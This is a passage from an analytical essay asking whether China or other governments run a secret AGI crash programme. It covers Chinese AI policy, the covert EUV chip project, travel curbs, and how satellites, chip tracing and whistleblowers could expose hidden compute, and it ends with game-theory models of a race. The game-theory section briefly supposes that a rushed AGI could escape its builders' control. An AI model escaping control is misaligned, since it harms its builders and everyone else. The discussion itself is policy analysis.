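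## The record of China and other governments

In November 2024 Jacob Helberg, a member of the commission that recommended an American AGI programme, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". His claim is harder to check than anything in the American record because Chinese officials rarely have to defend their decisions in open court or explain classified spending to a legislature. Outsiders depend on policy documents, usually in translation, and a few news reports with anonymous sources.

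### The dispute over the commission's claim

According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the commission's 793-page report mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages that recommend building it. Nothing in those passages shows that China is trying to build it too. The commission also made elementary mistakes, such as describing OpenAI as a model. Helberg may still be right, and he may have known things he couldn't publish, but the report gives readers no reason to believe him.

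Some American companies also stood to gain from the claim. Transformer recounts that Palantir and Scale AI, which sell AI to the military, pushed for a larger Pentagon AI budget to counter China. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024.

A comment by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, reprinted by Obsolete, gives the opposite view. It summarises what the American physicist Steve Hsu had heard from officials, investors and researchers in China in 2024: "There is no Chinese Manhattan Project." Hsu's contacts expected to let the Americans go first, catch up within a few years and sell the results more cheaply. Hsu had no obvious reason to play down a Chinese effort, since he had long predicted that Chinese science would overtake the West. But the comment is a second-hand account of one traveller's impressions, and anyone who knew of a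 secret programme would have been unlikely to tell him. Hsu also thought Chinese scientists did excellent work once the government gave them a clear target, which suggests that a programme could start quickly.

Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Beijing's ambitions for achievements. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it needs advanced chips to use that power for training models. It also hasn't drawn many of its best researchers home. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

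Qian's evidence is about how well China is doing, not what its government intends. The Soviet Union was years behind when it secretly decided to send a cosmonaut to the Moon, and its late start helped convince American analysts that it wasn't racing.

### What Beijing asks its officials to do

In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. American politicians often quote that goal, but less often the target attached to it, an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time). The government was presumably not expecting AGI by 2030, or it would have set a higher target.

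Later plans have focused on getting people to use AI. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims to bring AI into factories, laboratories, schools and hospitals. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, relaying an article in Foreign Policy, gives the plan's targets as 70% penetration of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but says it is unclear what these percentages measure. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars and robots, partly because of these policies and partly because they are short of chips.

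In October 2026 the Communist Party and the State Council issued 19 further measures. They call for wider adoption, technological self-reliance and systems to warn of risks, according to VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation*. They also discourage duplicative investment. The Manhattan Project paid for several routes to the same material because its managers cared more about time than money, so discouraging duplication looks like the opposite of a crash programme. But a government that wanted to merge its companies' efforts into one AGI project might also start by complaining about duplication.

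Beijing uses plans like these to tell thousands of provincial officials and state banks what to pay for. If the plans were only a disguise, those officials and banks would spend money on the wrong things. The plans are therefore good evidence of what the state wants most of its officials to do, but they reveal little about a project that needs only a few of them.

Translation adds some uncertainty. As Luong explained, the Chinese term for "artificial general intelligence" often just means broadly capable AI. In November 2026, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, used another ambiguous term when it warned that AI could threaten human survival in a 智能爆发. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates this as "intelligence explosion" but notes that some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst". If the stronger translation is right, people close to the leadership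 take runaway self-improvement seriously. That could lead them to want AGI first or to want nobody to build it, and the *Qiushi* article doesn't call for slowing down.

Chinese writers also disagree with one another, so an American looking for signs of a race could find them by quoting selectively. Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the security services, wrote in a Party newspaper that competition over security was moving from equipment to algorithms. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he wanted more central control over national security, less dependence on foreign technology, and a national network that uses AI to detect threats. Zhou Tianyong, a former official of the Central Party School, warns in *High Tech Is No Substitute for Economic Reform* against relying on high technology for China's growth. He thinks AI may destroy more income than it creates,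 and would prefer land reform.

The people in China who openly want AGI mostly run companies. Brookings names Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, and Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba. According to jacquesthibs, the lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The American situation is similar, with companies pursuing AGI and the government deciding how far to help or restrain them.

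### State money and military-civil fusion

At its peak, the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US GDP. The same share of China's GDP would be about 560 billion yuan a year, or roughly $80 billion. The national AI fund that the government set up in January 2025 has 60 billion yuan in total, about a ninth of that yearly sum. The third round of its main semiconductor fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan. If its managers spent it all over five years, they would spend about an eighth of a Manhattan-scale budget each year, and the money would go to the chip industry. Local governments and state banks add more, but nobody outside has a reliable total.

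Since 2022, the government has also steered the building of data centres towards inland regions with plenty of land and energy, through its "East Data, West Computing" project. The sites could serve a national training run, but they were planned before ChatGPT existed, and ordinary cloud companies use them.

Private spending in China doesn't make up the difference. According to Stanford's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion in 2026. Because private spending is much lower in China, a state programme of $80 billion a year would stand out more there than in the United States.

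Military-civil fusion is a long-standing Chinese policy of making civilian research and industry useful to the armed forces, and military research useful to industry. Xi Jinping has led a commission for it since 2017, and a law passed that year requires companies and citizens to assist intelligence work. These arrangements would let officials use a private lab for secret work without the voluntary contract that an American programme would probably need. However, the policy also covers ships, satellites and much else, and would exist whether or not anyone in Beijing wanted AGI, so it is weak evidence that China has a secret AGI programme.

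### The secret chipmaking project

China's closest known equivalent to the Manhattan Project is an attempt to build an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which uses light of very short wavelength to etch tiny circuits onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells these machines, and American pressure has kept it from selling any to China. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype could generate the right light but had not produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

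The state runs the project, and the electronics company Huawei coordinates thousands of engineers at companies and institutes across the country. One recruit received an identity card in a false name with his signing bonus, and then met former colleagues who were also using false names. Employees on Huawei's more sensitive teams often sleep at work during the week and have limited access to their phones. The people who gave Reuters these details compared the project to the Manhattan Project themselves.

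They were talking about chips, but Semafor described the machine as an AI project in its 2025 headline, *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'*. The table compares the two, and its entries are judgements based on public reports.

| Feature | Government policy on frontier AI | EUV project |
|---|---|---|
| State direction | Strong over exports, content and travel; companies choose what to train | Complete |
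| Funding | State funds far below 0.4% of GDP a year | Total unknown |
| Urgency | Adoption targets for 2027 and 2030 | Working chips wanted by 2028 |
| Secrecy | Public strategies and many public models, with growing restrictions | False names, a closed site and isolated teams |
| Single defined goal | No: wide use across the economy | Yes: a machine that makes advanced chips |

China would want EUV machines even without any interest in AGI, because phones and weapons also need advanced chips. The EUV project is therefore very weak evidence of an AGI programme. If anything, its schedule is slight evidence against one, because a government that hoped to reach AGI within three or four years could not wait until 2028 or 2030 for the first chips from an experimental machine.

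Beijing's treatment of foreign chips is stronger evidence. According to Brookings, after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing restricted imports to protect its own chip industry. President Trump said the Chinese "want to develop their own", according to ACS's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*. Chinese labs badly need these chips. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu allegedly delayed releases because it lacked chips, and that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind American ones. A government racing to reach AGI first would probably have bought all the H200s it could and worried about its domestic industry later. Beijing accepted slower progress at the frontier in exchange for independence, as a country preparing for a long competition would.

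The EUV project does show that China can organise a secret crash programme in peacetime. Chinese leaders had openly made chip independence a priority, and they kept only the machine secret. If they handled AGI the same way, they would openly make AGI a priority and hide the project to build it, but their public priority for AI is adoption.

### Restrictions on researchers and models

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval to travel abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. The report, which The Straits Times ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, cited anonymous sources who said that officials chose people by their importance to the country and not just by seniority. A state programme would need a list of such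 people before it could recruit anyone.

But there are simpler reasons for keeping such a list. American companies offer Chinese researchers enormous salaries, and Beijing had just ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. The people on the list also kept their ordinary jobs. A government that had recruited them for a secret programme would probably limit their travel, but so would one that feared losing them to American labs.

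In September officials reportedly extended the travel approvals to the spouses and children of some executives at AI and chip companies. 吳 (2026), in *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批*, and 정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, described the change in Taiwan and South Korea respectively. Both relied on Bloomberg, which cited anonymous sources, so neither article independently confirms its report. A State Council regulation is easier to verify. According to 吳, it has let officials stop people from leaving China since 15 September if they might endanger the country's industrial or technological security.

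Chinese labs have made the parameters of some of their best models free for anyone to download. 周 (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, presents this as a national strength and lists three leading models from the summer of 2026: Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3. Tan (2026), in *China wants the world to use its AI*, reports that Xi promised at a Shanghai conference in July to promote Chinese open-source models abroad. A state racing in secret to build AGI would have little reason to let its labs share such models with their competitors.

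This openness may not last. In the same month, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (Zhipu's international name). In October the commerce ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, and its draft could also restrict "world-leading" language models. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reported that by late November Alibaba had released its newest Qwen model without publishing its parameters.

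In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness against control. He points out that Xi called for both in the same speech and that Chinese leaders have paired development with security for years. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke reads the October proposal as a reminder that Beijing could stop the flow of models whenever it liked.

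A lab's decision to publish its best model is stronger evidence against a secret programme than a decision to keep it closed is evidence for one. Suppose a leading lab has a 50% chance of publishing its best model if there is no programme, and a 10% chance if there is one. Publication then has a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which cuts the odds of a programme to a fifth of what they were. Keeping the model closed has a ratio of 1.8 (90% to 50%), which less than doubles the odds. American labs keep their best models closed for commercial reasons, and Chinese labs may be doing the same now that their models are worth more.

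Chinese observers can make a similar list about the United States. 周's essay describes Washington as abandoning its hands-off approach. It mentions the $500 billion Stargate data-centre plan and reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has encouraged leading AI companies to discuss putting about 5% of their shares into a vehicle chosen by the government. A suspicious reader in Beijing could interpret these as preparations for a state programme, as one in Washington could interpret the travel limits.

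### What would change the reading

Judging by the public record, China's government seems to want AI throughout its economy and chips made at home, and it seems to treat its best researchers as assets to guard. Because it has strong control over its labs, it could move to a Manhattan-style programme faster than the United States could. There is little sign that it has done so, and it has not visibly used that control to make the labs build AGI.

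The absence of reports about a secret AGI programme gives this conclusion only limited support. The Shenzhen effort grew out of a six-year drive for chip independence and involved thousands of people, yet Reuters was the first to report the prototype, months after its completion. An AGI project that began in 2025 could easily still be unknown. But the Shenzhen case also shows that insiders sometimes talk, so several more years without reports would be stronger evidence than the absence so far.

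One new report as detailed as the Reuters investigation would outweigh all the strategy documents. Reuters drew on two people who knew about the project, others who confirmed parts of their account, and patent filings and recruitment notices that anyone could check. A claim from one unnamed official that China is building AGI in secret would deserve much less weight.

Changes in the use of chips could also signal a secret programme. Beijing can't speed up the arrival of EUV chips, but it could pool existing computers by ordering Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to hand theirs over, much as in Berg and Ho's American scenario. These companies' services, which hundreds of millions of people use, would then get worse or more expensive. If Beijing also dropped its limits on Nvidia imports while well-known researchers left their companies without appearing at new ones, a crash programme would be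 the most natural explanation.

### Other governments

In June 2026 the American government cut off access to Claude Fable 5 over a domestic cybersecurity concern, leaving its allies without the leading model. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) uses the episode to ask what it would take for countries other than the United States and China to build a frontier model of their own. He argues that if the best systems give their owners a decisive advantage and Washington can't be relied on to share them, any other country needs its own, however high the cost. He has doubts about both conditions, and expects some readers to treat his essay as a plan and others as proof that the plan would never work.

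He thinks no single middle power could pay for it. If Britain spent 0.4% of its GDP, the same share as the Manhattan Project, the whole programme would have about £12 billion a year, or roughly $16 billion. Anthropic, a single American company, is on course to spend about $18 billion on compute alone in 2026.

Leicht therefore proposes a coalition, most likely the European Union, Canada and Australia, with an open invitation to Britain, Japan and South Korea. He expects Washington to try to break it up, for instance by offering one member data centres and an exemption from export controls. To make leaving harder, the members would commit most of their money, staff and computing sites in advance.

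The European Union already has a smaller version of the idea, having set aside €20 billion for AI "gigafactories", very large data centres for training models. Spending at 0.4% of the Union's GDP would use up that sum in a little over three months, and Leicht complains that European institutions turn lofty ambitions into underfunded research subsidies. Supporters of a public European laboratory often take CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, as their model. CERN publishes its results and answers to more than twenty governments, so a laboratory that worked the same way could not be secret.

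Secrecy would be difficult for any of these countries. Several parliaments would have to approve the money, and the coalition would have to buy its chips from an American company under US export rules. According to 周, 60% of Europe's AI chips come from Nvidia. Wealthy Gulf monarchies don't face the same difficulty with parliaments, but they too need American permission to buy the most advanced chips. A middle power could still run a small secret project, perhaps by adapting a downloaded Chinese model for its intelligence service. Such a project might be dangerous, but it would build on published work and be far too small to count as a sprint to AGI.

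## Studies of whether a secret programme could be detected

In 2020 Levin and Maas reasoned that a secret American or Chinese sprint would have set off persistent rumours, because AI research was fairly open. They did not estimate how likely such a secret was to get out. Later work on monitoring helps to fill that gap, though most of it concerns how countries that had agreed to limit AI could check on one another. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists "a secret Manhattan Project for ASI" (artificial superintelligence) among the threats those checks would have to address.

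A treaty would make monitoring easier in one way, because inspectors could enter data centres, whereas a government that suspects a rival today has to rely on satellites, trade records and spies. But treaty inspectors would also have to find much smaller projects. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead other countries in limiting the size of training runs. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), this draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor clusters as small as 16 H100 chips. xAI used about 500 times that FLOP limit to train Grok 4. A state trying to overtake the frontier labs would need even more compute, and would leave larger traces than most of these studies assume.

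### Heat and power

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and a data centre needs large outdoor equipment to get rid of it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that analysts measure the chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images to infer how much power the whole site can draw. That total is typically about 1.3 times the computers' share. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds that analysts find sites through news, imagery and earlier research, and then look for permits and company disclosures.

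For example, Epoch AI's database entry *Google Omaha* covers a site in Nebraska with about 237 megawatts (MW) of power for its computers and the equivalent of 199,000 H100 chips, at an estimated cost of $9 billion. The database covers 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts (GW) of power for their computers, an average of about 157 MW each. One gigawatt would supply around a million American homes.

Satellites can also help find unannounced sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report a test of researcher Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. A 10 MW site holds roughly 10,000 H100s and needs cooling towers that are unusual for such a small building, while smaller sites have cooling equipment like that of hospitals and hotels. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that the 10 MW figure rests on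 this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The Manhattan-style project that Berg and Ho imagined would need 7.4 GW, 740 times as much as the smallest sites that the program reliably found. Other governments would almost certainly see new data centres built for such a project, but it would be harder for them to work out what the centres were for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Electricity records aren't enough to identify a site's purpose, because cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load day and night, and the United States has at least 137 of them.

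Sites under the 10 MW limit will also be able to hold more computing power as chips improve. Epoch expects Google Omaha to hold 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. At that efficiency, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000, more than twice as many as now.

Most of the sites in Epoch AI's database are American, and their owners have little reason to hide them. Permits and company statements will be harder to find for a secret site in China. Still, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November 2026 study of Huawei's Horinger data centre, so outsiders can learn something about large Chinese sites too. Checking such work takes skill, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch publishes its method but doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images.

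### Chips and other purchases

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so monitors can trace the chips from the factory to their buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's figures to show how well this works with public information. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the companies that own them. The sites in its database at the time held only 15% of the chips. It is clearly easier to learn who bought a chip than where it is, though a more thorough search would find more sites, since Epoch was looking only for the largest ones.

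Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. This gives a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. If all of the missing chips were in one place, each as fast as an H100 and running at 40% of its top speed in the number format Berg and Ho chose, they could repeat the training of Grok 4 in about a week. They would need about eight years to complete the run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP that Berg and Ho thought a national project could manage in 100 days. A secret project using the missing chips could therefore be dangerous without being a Manhattan-style programme.

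Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips monitors miss. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, a little under half of the middle estimate. Nobody doubts that the smuggling exists, though, and an observer may likewise need to see only a small part of a large programme to know that it exists, provided that part reveals its purpose.

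Chip purchases rarely stay secret. C4ADS (2026) traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through universities, South-East Asian intermediaries and the owners of a company that imported $4.6 billion worth. The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026) describes an analysis of six years of procurement records, which suggest that the Chinese armed forces tried quite openly to buy American technology. These records are weak evidence of an AGI programme, because an army can also use such chips for logistics, targeting or translation, but they do show that even a military buyer under sanctions leaves paperwork.

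Shortages of other equipment might be a clue. Time's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* quotes a prediction by Harris and Harris, who investigated the security of American AI development in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). They expect delivery times for Chinese generators and transformers to "lengthen mysteriously" as China diverts equipment to its own data centres. But the worldwide boom in data centre construction also lengthens delivery times, and a trade dispute would too. The signal would be stronger if Chinese factories were producing more transformers while foreign customers in every industry received fewer.

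### Researchers, insiders and budgets

Scher thinks AI research is harder to detect than the secret weapons programmes of the past, because chips and data centres are its only inputs with a notable physical footprint, and small experiments need very little of either. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, which found that researchers had developed around half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to develop more advanced AI has to test them with far more computers.

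Researchers are easier to count. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of them matter to frontier AI, and monitors could follow their publications, conference visits and changes of employer. Suppose a government watches 10,000 researchers, of whom 1,000 drop out of public view each year for ordinary reasons. If a secret programme recruited 200 of them, the total would rise to about 1,200, which could be chance or a change in company policy. If all 200 came from the 1,000 most prominent researchers, of whom only 100 would normally drop out of view, the number of disappearances in that group would roughly triple. The labs' own secrecy weakens this method too. Only two of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include monitoring researchers' employment, while six include satellites.

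Whistleblowers come first in Scher's list of ways to find covert projects. He suggests rewards like those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. If each of *n* people who know the secret has an independent chance *p* of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

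*1 − (1 − p)^n*

If each insider independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing a secret programme in a given year, a programme with 500 insiders has a 39% chance of exposure each year, and one with 3,000 has a 95% chance. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* similarly argues that building superintelligence would take a huge workforce and that leaks become more likely as more people know.

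The Soviet Union hid the scale of its biological weapons programme for some 16 years, even though tens of thousands of people worked in it. Either very few of them understood the whole programme, or each had much less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of talking. Fear also affects everyone in a programme at once, so their chances of talking aren't independent. Automation could make leaks even less likely, because a lab that needs fewer people has fewer potential informants. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research by the time any treaty takes effect.

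Spending also leaves traces, but a state can spread it over many accounts. Published American spending totals leave little room to hide a programme costing 0.4% of GDP, but China publishes much less. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) includes financial transactions among the things a country can monitor without its rival's permission. A payment can identify a supplier, and comparing the order with those of the supplier's other customers may then show whether it was unusual.

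### What the verification studies conclude

Most of these studies compare methods without estimating the chance of catching a cheat. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, comes closest to giving such an estimate. It accompanies the group's scenario for an agreement in which America and China would audit each other's data centres. The table compares it with two other studies from 2025 and the work of Wasil and colleagues. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks, and Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, ask which rules anyone could verify.

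| Study | Activity monitors must find | Conclusion | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Unauthorised data centres and AI development | Satellites and trade data can reveal large sites | Weak against determined concealment or violations in software |
| Baker and colleagues | Undeclared clusters, including networks of small ones | Whistleblowers and chip records could still work when clusters are small | Imagery works best alongside inspections of suspect sites |
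| Harack and colleagues | Rule-breaking in data centres | Verification looks possible within a few years | Needs serious effort and new hardware |
| AI Futures Project | A Chinese effort to divert chips, begun a year before the agreement | It could get 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving America unambiguous proof | An 80% range; members of the team had different intuitions |

The AI Futures Project's range would be about 20,000 to 280,000 of today's 20.2 million chips. The estimate assumes that the US government carries out the plan competently. It also concerns "unambiguous" detection, and American officials might suspect a project of that size long before they could prove it to anyone else. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, says that the group expects monitors to locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country would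 need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with the other 1.5%.

Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar view by a different method. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be difficult to hide. Both studies rely heavily on public information and rough judgement, so their agreement is only modest support for this view. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are hopeful for another reason, arguing that physical inspections can often make up for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspections help only if both governments agree to let the inspectors in.

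### What a year of silence is worth

Suppose an analyst gives a 10% chance that a rival has a secret programme. She then looks for a year and finds nothing. Assume also that there are no false alarms, so she would certainly find nothing if there were no programme. If a real programme would leave traces that she would find with probability *d*, her new estimate is

*0.1 × (1 − d) / (0.1 × (1 − d) + 0.9)*

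With *d* at 80%, the result is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2%. With *d* at 30%, it is 0.07 / 0.97, or about 7%. The same empty file therefore lowers her estimate from 10% much further when *d* is high.

Waiting longer helps less than it would if each year gave her an independent chance of detecting a programme. With independent chances, three silent years would lower her estimate that one exists to about 0.1% in the first case and 4% in the second. But a programme that she missed once is probably of a kind that she is bad at finding. Suppose she had thought a secret programme equally likely to be easy to detect (an 80% chance each year) or hard to detect (30%). After one silent year, there is a 78% chance that any undetected programme is the hard kind, so another silent year is weaker evidence than the first.

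Detection may also come too late. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development while their stock of computers keeps growing. In its example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it starts cheating at once, but only 5.7 months if it waits two years, because by then it has more compute. These numbers come from a scenario and are not presented as estimates of real countries, but they show how a yearly detection rate can overstate the chance of finding a programme in time. If traces turn up at a steady rate, an 80% chance of finding a programme within a year means only a 55% chance within six months, and a 30% chance becomes 16%.

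The assumption of no false alarms doesn't hold for rumours. The essay *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* speculates that a huge command complex near Beijing could hide an AGI data centre, but admits there is no public evidence of large computing facilities there. People would write such essays whether or not China had a programme. Suppose that rumours circulate in 90% of years with a programme and 40% of years without one. Hearing them would then raise the analyst's estimate of the chance that a programme exists from 10% to 20%, and hearing none would lower it to about 2%.

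By late 2026 so many people were speculating about secret AGI projects that no one could expect a year without rumours. Levin and Maas did specify credible voices, which is still a useful part of their test. A named engineer with documents would be far stronger evidence than a hundred essays. But a credible source may never come forward. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes three possible futures for a very powerful Chinese model, and in one of them labs and ministries keep it to themselves while outsiders hear only rumours. Levin and Maas were probably right that a sprint would start people talking, but such talk no longer shows whether one is happening.

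### A programme inside existing data centres

A state that took over part of a company's computing would not need a new building. The chips would already be in place, their purchase would have looked commercial, and the cooling equipment would look the same from above. Epoch's entry for Google Omaha lists Google as the owner of the chips but Google DeepMind only as a speculative user. If analysts aren't sure which part of a company uses a site, they will not detect a classified training run there.

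Such a run could be very large. Epoch AI estimates that the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which Oracle operates for OpenAI, has the equivalent of about 1,019,000 H100s, roughly as many as might be missing from the count of the world's chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China's national total matters less than whether Beijing can concentrate enough chips in one lab. It says China already has enough chips to match leading American training runs, though not the much larger runs the paper expects by 2030.

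Koopmanschap and Barten consider known data centres the easier part of a treaty to verify, since inspectors could watch each chip or, as a last resort, switch the site off. Harack and colleagues describe a scheme that would add special monitoring hardware and a jointly checked data centre to run sensitive computations. Without a treaty, known data centres become the harder part, because a rival can photograph a new site in the desert but has no right to ask what a familiar one is computing. In 2026 the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways of monitoring compute without the other side's consent, which suggests it considers existing methods inadequate.

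The programme's size might still reveal it. Berg and Ho suggested that the government could expand a site such as Abilene by requisitioning electricity from nearby power stations. Bringing it up to 7.4 GW would take about 2% of the state's generating capacity, which the utilities would notice. A programme that borrowed a tenth of the capacity at each of several sites would not have this problem. Outsiders would then depend on customers who lost capacity, and on people inside the companies, for evidence of the programme.

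### Espionage at the labs

Rival governments could learn of a secret programme by spying, without waiting for an insider to come forward. In October 2026 US authorities arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, alleging that he had hidden a recording device in a conference-room television. ABP Live's *Saudi National Arrested For Planting Recording Device At OpenAI San Francisco Office* reports that the company's security staff found the device in late September, and found a second one in his bag. Timothy Frudd, a reporter for The Epoch Times, writes that, according to the court complaint, people often used the room for confidential meetings, including some about the company's work with governments. Someone might mention a state programme in those meetings.

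The allegation is unproven, and it is unclear whether the device recorded anything. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that Alfozan took model parameters, source code or customer data. The charge concerns the use of a recording device, not work for a foreign state. Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, still said the case showed "the lengths that people will go to" to catch up with America. His job gives him a reason to stress the threat.

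In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding began copying files about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers in 2022, while setting up his own company in China. Google did not discover the copying until late 2023. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work, though the company believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government.

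According to Time, Harris and Harris concluded that neither the labs nor their data centres were secure enough to stop a capable state from stealing a model. If so, a secret programme that relied on these companies would be poorly protected from the rivals it most needed to deceive. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* predicts that foreign agencies, particularly China's, would discover such a programme anyway, and suggests that governments may therefore see less point in secrecy. A state could respond by tightening security around a lab, but sudden clearances and new guards would themselves be signs of a programme.

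Governments usually keep secret what their spies learn, as Moscow did after receiving the British findings on the atomic bomb in 1941. Beijing could know about an American programme for years while journalists and researchers found nothing, and Washington could equally know about a Chinese one. The public might then see only the rival government's reaction, such as a sudden decision to pool its own labs' computers without saying why.

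## Models, simulation games and forecasts of a state race

How a government reacts to signs of a rival's sprint depends partly on what it thinks it could gain by sprinting too. Levin and Maas expected a one-off prisoner's dilemma on the runway, but they state this briefly, citing a 1982 article on international cooperation, and don't work out the payoffs. Several later writers have worked them out, and some think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong game.

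### Two games that differ in one number

In this model, two states each choose between holding back and sprinting, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoff to one of them, and the other faces the same numbers.

| | Rival holds back | Rival sprints |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Sprint | 5 in the first game, 3 in the second | 1 |

In the first game, a state that sprints alone gets 5 because it wins a decisive lead. In the second it gets only 3, because a rushed AGI might escape control and harm its builder along with everyone else.

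The first game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state scores higher by sprinting, whether its rival holds back (5 against 4) or sprints (1 against 0). Both therefore sprint and get 1 each, although they would get 4 each if both held back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each would score higher by breaking the promise.

In the second game the best choice depends on trust. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q*, its average payoff is 4*q* from holding back and 3*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 2*q*, from sprinting. The two are equal when *q* is 50%, so a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is 70% likely to do so (2.8 against 2.4) and sprint if it thinks the chance is 30% (1.6 against 1.2). Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a coordination game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong essay, objects to the looser use of "prisoner's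 dilemma", since in a true one defection is the better choice whatever the other player does.

Even if Levin and Maas are wrong about the game, they could be right about the outcome, because suspicion that a rival is about to sprint lowers *q*, and once *q* falls below 50%, both states sprint in the second game too. But the remedies differ, because good enough evidence that the rival is holding back would prevent a sprint in the second game, while in the first, a state certain of its rival's restraint would take advantage of it.

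The two governments may also expect different payoffs. Suppose one expects a payoff of 5 from sprinting alone and the other expects 3. The first will always sprint, and if the second knows this, it should sprint too. One government that dismisses the danger is enough to start a race, so it matters a good deal whether a president who calls warnings about AI a hoax believes it.

### When the risk outweighs the prize

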